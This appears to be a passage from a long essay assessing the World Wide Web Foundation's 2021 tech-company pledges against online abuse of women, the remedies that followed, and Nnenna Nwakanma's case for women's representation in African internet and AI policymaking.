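In *A web for everyone*, Townsend (2022), the Foundation's interim director of policy, gave its own assessment. She saw some progress at most of the companies, but wrote that they were still not open about how much abuse there was or whether any of their changes had reduced it.

The campaign's best-known statistic is a 2020 finding by the Economist Intelligence Unit that 38% of women worldwide had directly experienced online abuse. Among younger women, the figure was 45%. Both the Foundation's announcement and an open letter from more than 200 prominent women, including Julia Gillard and Graça Machel, used the 38% finding. The study also found that 85% of women had witnessed online violence against women, Salyer reported in *200 women call on tech giants to prioritize online safety. Here's how*.

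The study counted a wide range of behaviour, from harassment and hate speech to impersonation, defamation and misinformation. The 38% may therefore include women who were the subject of false stories but were never threatened. The figure also depends on what women remember and are willing to report, and a survey of women who are online misses those who have left because of abuse.

Townsend (2024), in *World Wide Web Foundation's Contribution to 2023-2024 WSIS Outcomes*, told a United Nations commission that, in the Foundation's data, 40% of women journalists in Paraguay and 100% of those in Bangladesh had experienced harassment. She thought only differences in definition and method could explain the gap. Without shared definitions, she wrote, no country has reliable figures on how common or severe the abuse is, or how it changes over time.

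The 38% figure is good enough to show that abuse is common, but someone would have had to ask the same questions again after 2021 to show whether the pledges worked. Instead, people kept using the old figure, and *Prevention by Design* (Slachmuijlder and Bonilla, 2025) still cited it five years later.

### Leaving the work to women

Marwa Azelmat of the Association for Progressive Communications and three co-writers criticised the pledges on the feminist technology site GenderIT. They welcomed the pledges as a concrete and necessary step but expected no structural change, because women were still responsible for keeping themselves safe. A woman under attack has to recognise the abuse, find the right setting and report the posts, often while more are arriving. They also blamed algorithms that amplify abuse because posts that spread quickly and stir emotion are profitable. None of the eight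 pledges dealt directly with these algorithms.

Restricting replies has a price too. A politician who shuts out strangers also shuts out voters, and a trader shuts out customers.

Some of the new tools did reduce the work women had to do. Once a user had switched it on, Safety Mode blocked accounts automatically, and Twitter's new reporting process let her describe what had happened without working out which rule the post had broken. On the Web Foundation's project site, Dhrodia answered the wider criticism by arguing that nobody can quickly undo the sexism behind abuse, but companies can redesign the spaces where it thrives. This is a fair defence of starting with design, but a weaker one of starting with settings for the target, since Twitter's prompt was also a design change and was aimed at the sender.

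By 2022 the Foundation had accepted much of the criticism. Azelmat helped write that year's review, and Townsend acknowledged that reporting comes after the harm and that women have to learn a new system to do it. She wrote that reporting can retraumatise a woman and, without a clear response, may do more harm than good.

Attackers can also misuse reporting tools through malicious flagging, in which they report a woman's legitimate posts or account as breaking the rules in the hope that the platform will remove them. The Foundation studied the practice with the researcher Carolina Are, according to Townsend. Malicious flagging complicates the 2021 pledges, because simpler reporting forms are also easier for attackers to use. Companies can reduce the risk by judging reports by their content instead of their number, but that requires moderators who understand the language and the context.

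For a study of online violence against women in politics, the National Democratic Institute worked with local partners to compile lists of abusive terms, and in Kenya the list had to mix Swahili and English. A filter that covers only English insults would miss much of the abuse there. By the time of the 2022 review, TikTok had safety advisory councils for the United States, Europe, Asia-Pacific, and the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, but none for sub-Saharan Africa. Twitter had council members from poorer regions, but some complained that the company asked for their advice only after it had drafted its policies.

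No one could enforce the pledges. The announcement gave no deadlines or penalties, and the companies controlled most of the data that would show whether they had kept their word. GenderIT's writers wanted them to publish moderators' average response time and the number of moderators for each region and language. The 2022 reviewers called for a global accountability mechanism, with regular meetings between companies and civil society groups. That would probably give women's groups earlier notice and more influence, but a company that ignored them would still risk only bad publicity. The groups also need to be paid for this work. Townsend reported that companies regularly ask civil society leaders to advise, for little or no money, on whether to remove an account.

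### After the Foundation

Twitter, the most successful company in the review, soon changed course. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, dissolved its safety council that December and ended free access to its data the following year. The reviewers had singled out that access as helpful to independent researchers.

The Foundation's yearly monitoring did not last either. In her 2024 account of its recent work for the United Nations, Townsend cited the 2022 review and a newer analysis of data, policies and laws on abuse, but no second review of the four companies. That September, Berners-Lee and Leith announced the closure of the Foundation, leaving the pledges without the organisation that had promised to check them.

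Fake sexual images have become much easier to make. After Diane Rwigara announced in 2017 that she would run for president of Rwanda, she said that trolls acting for the government were circulating doctored nude photographs of her (Agunwa, 2024). Making those pictures required editing skills, but AI tools can now produce similar ones from an ordinary photograph. Aparo (2026), in *Rethinking Platform Design and Accountability to Combat TFGBV in Africa*, listed sexual deepfakes among the abuses that stop African women from taking part equally online.

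StopNCII.org, an older remedy, is only partly suited to faked intimate images. Meta and the UK Revenge Porn Helpline launched the site in December 2021 for people who fear that someone will share their intimate images. It creates a digital fingerprint of the image on the user's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which block matching files. The user must have the image first, but may not know that a fake exists until it has spread. The maker of a fake can also easily produce another with a different fingerprint.

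Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to the European Commission. The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Unlike the 2021 pledges, it is law, and it does not depend on women changing their settings. But a woman in Abidjan benefits only if the makers also withdraw their apps outside the EU or her own government passes a similar law.

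The Tony Blair Institute counted 29 African countries with cybersecurity legislation and 17 with laws on online harassment and bullying, but found that most of the legislation did not mention women or gender-based abuse. The African Union (AU) has since adopted its first convention on ending violence against women and girls. Liberata Mulamula, the AU's special envoy on women, peace and security, told Global Voices that governments must make cybersecurity central when they implement the convention. *Emerging trends weaponizing online sexual exploitation and abuse against feminists* (2025), published by the West African women's network RFLD, called for national laws in line with the convention and for strong enforcement.

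Enforcement is probably the harder part. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, and even a good national law does little if the police will not take a complaint. This is why the R in REACT included training for police and judges. Africa Renewal reported that when the Kenyan woman whose pictures appeared in her village's Facebook group went to a police station, the first officers she spoke to scolded her and said it was not a criminal case but indecent behaviour on her part.

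## Women, and African women, in internet and AI policymaking

Online abuse drives some women out of public life, which leaves fewer of them to write the laws, budgets and platform rules that might reduce the abuse. Nwakanma called for a wider mix of people in internet policymaking well before the Foundation's campaign against abuse, most visibly in three speeches between 2013 and 2015, though she said little about women in them.

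### Three speeches

On 22 October 2013, Nwakanma spoke for civil society at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum in Bali. The text on her blog, *Internet Governance Forum opening ceremony speech* (Nwakanma, 2013), has one line about women, a call for "mainstreaming gender equity, youth engagement and remote participation at all levels". Her list of people to whom the internet should bring opportunities includes indigenous, illiterate, nomadic and rural people and those in landlocked and island countries, but not women.

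A more general remark that Nwakanma made in Bali has turned out to be more useful to women. People who work on internet policy call their method multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss policy together. She said it was not clear how well they were doing this, and suggested measuring it. The Internet Governance Forum's coalition on gender now does some of this measuring. Each year it collects figures on the balance of women and men in the sessions and on how far the topics cover gender, and publishes the results as report cards, a speaker explained in the forum's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2022).

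She went further on 23 April 2014 at NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance, where she again represented civil society. Her text is in the Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma delivers keynote speech at opening ceremony of NETmundial* (2014). She thought the multistakeholder approach was losing its meaning, and asked for "meaningful participation from developing countries and under-represented groups", not superficial training for a few people. She also asked who would pay, and suggested using part of the fees for domain names. Without funding, an invitation is of little use to someone who can't afford to travel.

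The next day was Girls in ICT Day, and she ended by talking about women. "Girls, it is up to us to seize the Internet and rock the world," she said. She then named 13 women who worked at the Foundation or on internet governance elsewhere, including Anriette Esterhuysen in Africa and Anja Kovacs in India. She added that this was not a women-only zone and thanked the men who did the same work.

By contrast, in her 2015 speech to the forum in João Pessoa, she spoke of women mainly as people without an internet connection. According to the Web Foundation's *We must put people at the heart of the Web* (2015), she said that over 60% of the world was offline, "most of them women or rural dwellers". She welcomed the new United Nations goal of using technology to advance women's empowerment, but did not mention women in decision-making.

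All three speeches present women as one excluded group among several, and none is about women's representation. This is partly because she was speaking for all of civil society and had a few minutes to mention many groups. Her case for women in policymaking has to be pieced together from these speeches and what she said elsewhere.

### Her case for representation

Nwakanma's case for including women in policymaking rests on equal standing. She was born in eastern Nigeria in 1970, the third girl in her family, at a time when many people there did not consider a girl a full human being. She said on So This Is My Why that she had no name for three months, until her father came home, said he wanted his girl and called her Nnenna, "mother to the father". She took from this that being human is enough to deserve respect, and she cited the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.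 Her 2019 statement that women's place in technology is a right and not "help" applies the same idea to work. On this view, women do not have to prove that policy gets better when they help make it, any more than men do. But it is hard to tell from this argument how many women should take part, or which ones.

She also relies on the idea that people affected by a policy know things about it that others don't. She has not set this out as a theory, but she and Brandusescu called for solutions "led and owned by local actors" in their 2018 report, and she gave an example on 10 September 2025. She was speaking in a webinar held by DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, on the African Digital Compact, the African Union's framework for digital policy (Digital Watch, *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact*, 2025). When a participant posted a link about the European Union and data, Nwakanma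 replied that it was for people who do not need a visa. She listed what Africans hand over to get a British or European one: fingerprints, a work contract, six months of bank statements and information about their children. She added that the United Kingdom had asked for the papers to her land.

Someone who has never filled in the form may not know there is a problem. But officials could learn about it from a survey or a hearing, so this is a reason to consult people, and only sometimes a reason to give them a seat. A seat matters when those in charge can ignore what they hear, or ask too late, as the members of Twitter's safety council complained.

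In 2014 Nwakanma dismissed training for "a few persons", and in 2019 she made much the same point to GalTalksTech about having a few women in a few places. She proposed targets. One woman on a committee of twenty can lose every vote, and her colleagues may treat her as the voice of all women. A target doesn't solve these problems, but it gives people outside the committee a number to check.

### Policy failure or somebody's interest

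In the interview with So This Is My Why, Nwakanma also explained why inequality lasts. "Some people benefit from injustice," she said, and people whose privileges, authority or income are under threat will try to stop the change. She was talking about governments that restrict the internet, and she gave racism as another example. Applying this to women in policymaking is an inference, but her earlier remarks in the interview about the value people put on girls support it.

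It is slightly at odds with the 2018 report's diagnosis of "policy failure". The two diagnoses are compatible, since officials' interests can explain why a failure goes on for decades, but they call for different remedies. If a minister neglects women because nobody has shown him the figures, better data may be enough, and advice and training can also help. If he neglects them because his allies hold the posts and contracts that women would compete for, the policy has not failed from his point of view, and he will probably change it only under a binding rule or public pressure.

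The explanation from self-interest is also more convincing for committee seats than for internet access. A telephone company earns money from every woman who comes online, and no man has to go offline to make room for her. A committee has a fixed number of seats, so giving more of them to women leaves fewer for men. One would therefore expect more resistance to women on committees, and more talk about how hard it is to find qualified women.

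### Côte d'Ivoire's register of women

Côte d'Ivoire has tested that last excuse. When Alassane Ouattara became president in 2011, he found that nobody knew where to look for women to appoint to senior posts. This is the account of his adviser on gender, Euphrasie Kouassi Yao, in *Le Compendium des compétences féminines ivoiriennes est désormais porté par l'Unesco* (Abié, 2022). He asked for a list, and Yao built the Compendium des compétences féminines, a register that any woman who considers herself competent can join for free. (Brandusescu and Nwakanma tell its origin differently, as an independent project that persuaded the government to take it over.)

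The register had 12,000 members by its sixth year and more than 14,000 at the end of 2017, but growth then slowed, and it had about 15,000 in 2022. Yao said the old database had become obsolete and a new one could hold five million names.

The register made it hard for an Ivorian minister to claim that there were no women to consider, but not all of the 14,000 women in it would be candidates for a given job. Women enter themselves, and Yao's claim that each of them is the best in her field cannot be literally true. A minister who needs a telecoms regulator would get more help from the smaller directory of senior women that Yao's team compiled with the national statistics institute. Yao also used the register to find fields with few women, such as mining. The shortage in those fields may be partly real, and the remedy is training.

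The evidence that the register led to appointments is weaker. Brandusescu and Nwakanma called it "a powerful driver" of political appointments but gave no figures. *Women's political participation and representation in Côte d'Ivoire*, an article on an independent evaluation of the register from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, credits the register with appointments to public bodies. It cites women's shares of 30% in the Economic and Social Council and 21% in the government. A woman prominent enough to become a minister would probably have been on the register anyway, so judging its effect would require the same percentages from before 2011, or a count of the women whom officials first found through it.

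The election figures are better because they cover several years. Yao's programme trained almost 1,000 women for politics, and the number of women who stood in legislative elections rose from 105 in 2011 to 328 in 2016 and 452 in 2021. However, these figures don't show how many women won, and without the number of men who stood, one can't tell how far women's share of candidates rose. In October 2019 the country also adopted a law to promote women's representation in elected assemblies, according to a submission by the Government of Côte d'Ivoire (2022), and this law might explain the last increase.

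Yao had wanted such a law herself. As minister for women in 2016, she worked on a quota because, she said, training would never reach everybody and some people would stay blind to gender. She blamed mentality, where Nwakanma might have blamed interest, but both concluded that having capable women available was not enough without a rule. In March, the Ivorian daily Fraternité Matin (2026) reported that several constraints were still slowing progress towards parity despite a solid legal framework.

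### AI and control over African data

Nwakanma introduced herself in the 2025 webinar as "an AI global ambassador". She said she was in Italy that day because the Pope was interested in AI and had invited a few people to talk with him about it. The title probably comes from SwissCognitive, a private AI network that profiles her on its site. Its ambassadors share knowledge about AI through talks, articles and meetings, according to SwissCognitive's *Global Network of Experts Shaping the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The title recognises her standing but is not a public office. A CyberPeace Institute profile adds that she was nominated as an expert for the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which does not mean she was appointed.

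When the moderator asked what policies Africa needed for AI, Nwakanma talked almost entirely about data. She said European governments already hold Africans' financial, family and health records and share them with one another, while African countries refuse to share with their neighbours. She was working on health data at the time, and described countries that insist on keeping such data at home but readily give it to an organisation based in France or the United Kingdom. She proposed that African countries act together.

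When asked about a specifically African AI, Nwakanma said there was no such thing, just as there was no African internet, but that Africans could have technology for their own problems. She had earlier described the skills she hoped for in ten years' time, "so that we don't just consume, but we also create".

Nwakanma also wants a digital identity card that works across the continent, so that a doctor in Dakar could call up the records of a patient from Lagos. This would help patients far from home, but, as with Mafubo's hospital records, it would also let many more people see their files. "African control" of data can easily mean control by African governments, some of which spy on their citizens. A woman who wants to keep a pregnancy or a police complaint private needs control over her own record, whichever continent it is stored on.

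Nwakanma also proposed counting dignity, alongside money, as a measure of success. She gave no indicator for it, but her examples suggest some, such as how long it takes to get a passport or how many documents a visa requires. She wanted progress to be measured from the starting point as well, because a runner who goes from 0 to 60 has covered more ground than one who goes from 50 to 100. This is fair to poor countries, but it can also make them look better off than they are. By her measure, women in Sub-Saharan Africa have done slightly better than men in mobile internet use since 2017, but they are still far behind.

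### Women in AI policy

She did not mention women in AI policy in the webinar, and she seems to have said very little about the subject anywhere. But she argues that Africans should create AI and not only use it, and that women have the same standing as men. From this one can infer that she would want African women to be among the people who build AI and set its rules, in numbers that someone can check.

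The gap in internet use provides another reason, which she has not given. The ITU's 2025 figures show 31% of women and 40% of men in Africa online, so if Africa has as many women as men, women make up about 44% of users (31 ÷ 71). They also post less on public questions. If the 29% gap in commenting from the Foundation's 2020 survey held for users across Africa, and everyone who commented did so equally often, women would write about 38% of the comments. An AI model trained on those comments would learn what Africans think of clinics, schools and market fees mostly from men.

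The size of this effect is uncertain, and developers can correct for it by giving more weight to what women write. To do that, they need to know which writers are women, but sex-disaggregated data is missing here too, and collecting it may intrude on the writers' privacy. Weighting would not help much with other systems. For example, a lender that scores applicants by their phone records has almost no data on a woman who borrows her brother's phone.

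GIZ, the German government's development agency, launched an initiative at Davos in 2025 to support African women in politics on AI. In GIZ's *The responsible use of AI could be a game changer in Africa*, Anna Sophie Herken of its management board argues that a just transformation through AI needs women leaders. Some African women already have technical knowledge. Botti-Lodovico (2024), in *Against All Odds*, describes African women among the researchers who are building AI for local problems with little money, data or computing power.

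In the webinar, Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, a former Kenyan minister for information and the digital economy, raised the inclusion of women. She said that people had been discussing gender for many years and still were, and that everyone had to do something in their own field. The speakers said little else on the subject, although three of the five were women, according to Digital Watch. One can count this against the case for representation, or argue that equal standing includes the freedom to discuss other subjects, such as visas.

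### Whether more women would change decisions

The policy researcher Angella Ndaka, in Taylor & Francis' *Inspiring women in AI*, advises women to enter the field "not as a tokenistic addition, but as a change maker". Whether a woman can follow that advice depends a good deal on the post she holds. Women now serve in every branch of Côte d'Ivoire's security forces, which would count as progress under a target based on headcount. But Diallo, in *Étude femme et secteur de la sécurité*, found them mainly in subordinate jobs with no real influence or power to decide.

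Another worry is that educated women from the cities will speak for poor and rural ones. The Ivorian register's members were mostly urban, and International IDEA advised it to get closer to women in the countryside. Nwakanma's own background is mixed. She grew up in a village without electricity or telephones, where her father wrote other people's letters for them, so she knows things that few people at international meetings do. But she then went to a selective school and has spent decades travelling between conferences. Her visa story describes the troubles of a woman who has land papers and a bank account. A farmer who has never applied for a visa might have different priorities, and people would need to ask her to find out.

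Two of Nwakanma's requests in Bali would help with this. She asked for remote participation and for better internet governance within countries, "because that is where 'home' is". A rural women's group has a much better chance of reaching a ministry in its own capital than a forum in Brazil.

The hardest objection to answer from speeches and registers is that women in office may decide just as men do. Comparing places that elect women with places that don't helps little, because their voters probably differ too. The economists Chattopadhyay and Duflo avoided this problem in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) by studying India, which reserves a third of village council headships for women. The rule that picks the councils works like a lottery, so villages with a reserved post are otherwise much like the rest. They compared what 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan built with what villagers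 had complained about.

Councils with a headship reserved for a woman spent more on the things that women complained about, which in both West Bengal and Rajasthan included drinking water. In West Bengal, where women complained about roads more than men did, councils under women built more of them, while in Rajasthan, where women complained about roads less than men did, they built fewer. The women heads were therefore following the priorities of women where they lived rather than a fixed idea of women's projects. They did this despite having less schooling and political experience than the men, which is good evidence against the view that women who owe their post to a quota are bound to be tokens.

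It is unclear how far this carries over to internet and AI policy. A village head has a budget and can build a well that everyone can see, whereas a woman who speaks at the Internet Governance Forum has no budget to redirect, because the Forum only discusses policy. Women in a village may agree that they need water, while women in Lagos or Abidjan may well disagree about how to regulate AI, or have no view yet. The Indian village heads also came from the places they governed, unlike most members of an international panel. In an assessment of the Ivorian quota, Kesse (2024) points out that researchers have studied quotas much less in West Africa than in Western countries.

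The result should apply best to bodies that divide money among specific things people can request, such as Africa's universal service funds. Their managers choose between phone masts, cheaper handsets and training, and offline women and men differ in which of these they need most. Giving a woman real authority over such a fund, particularly a woman who knows the villages it is meant to serve, would probably change more than adding another woman to a conference panel about AI.
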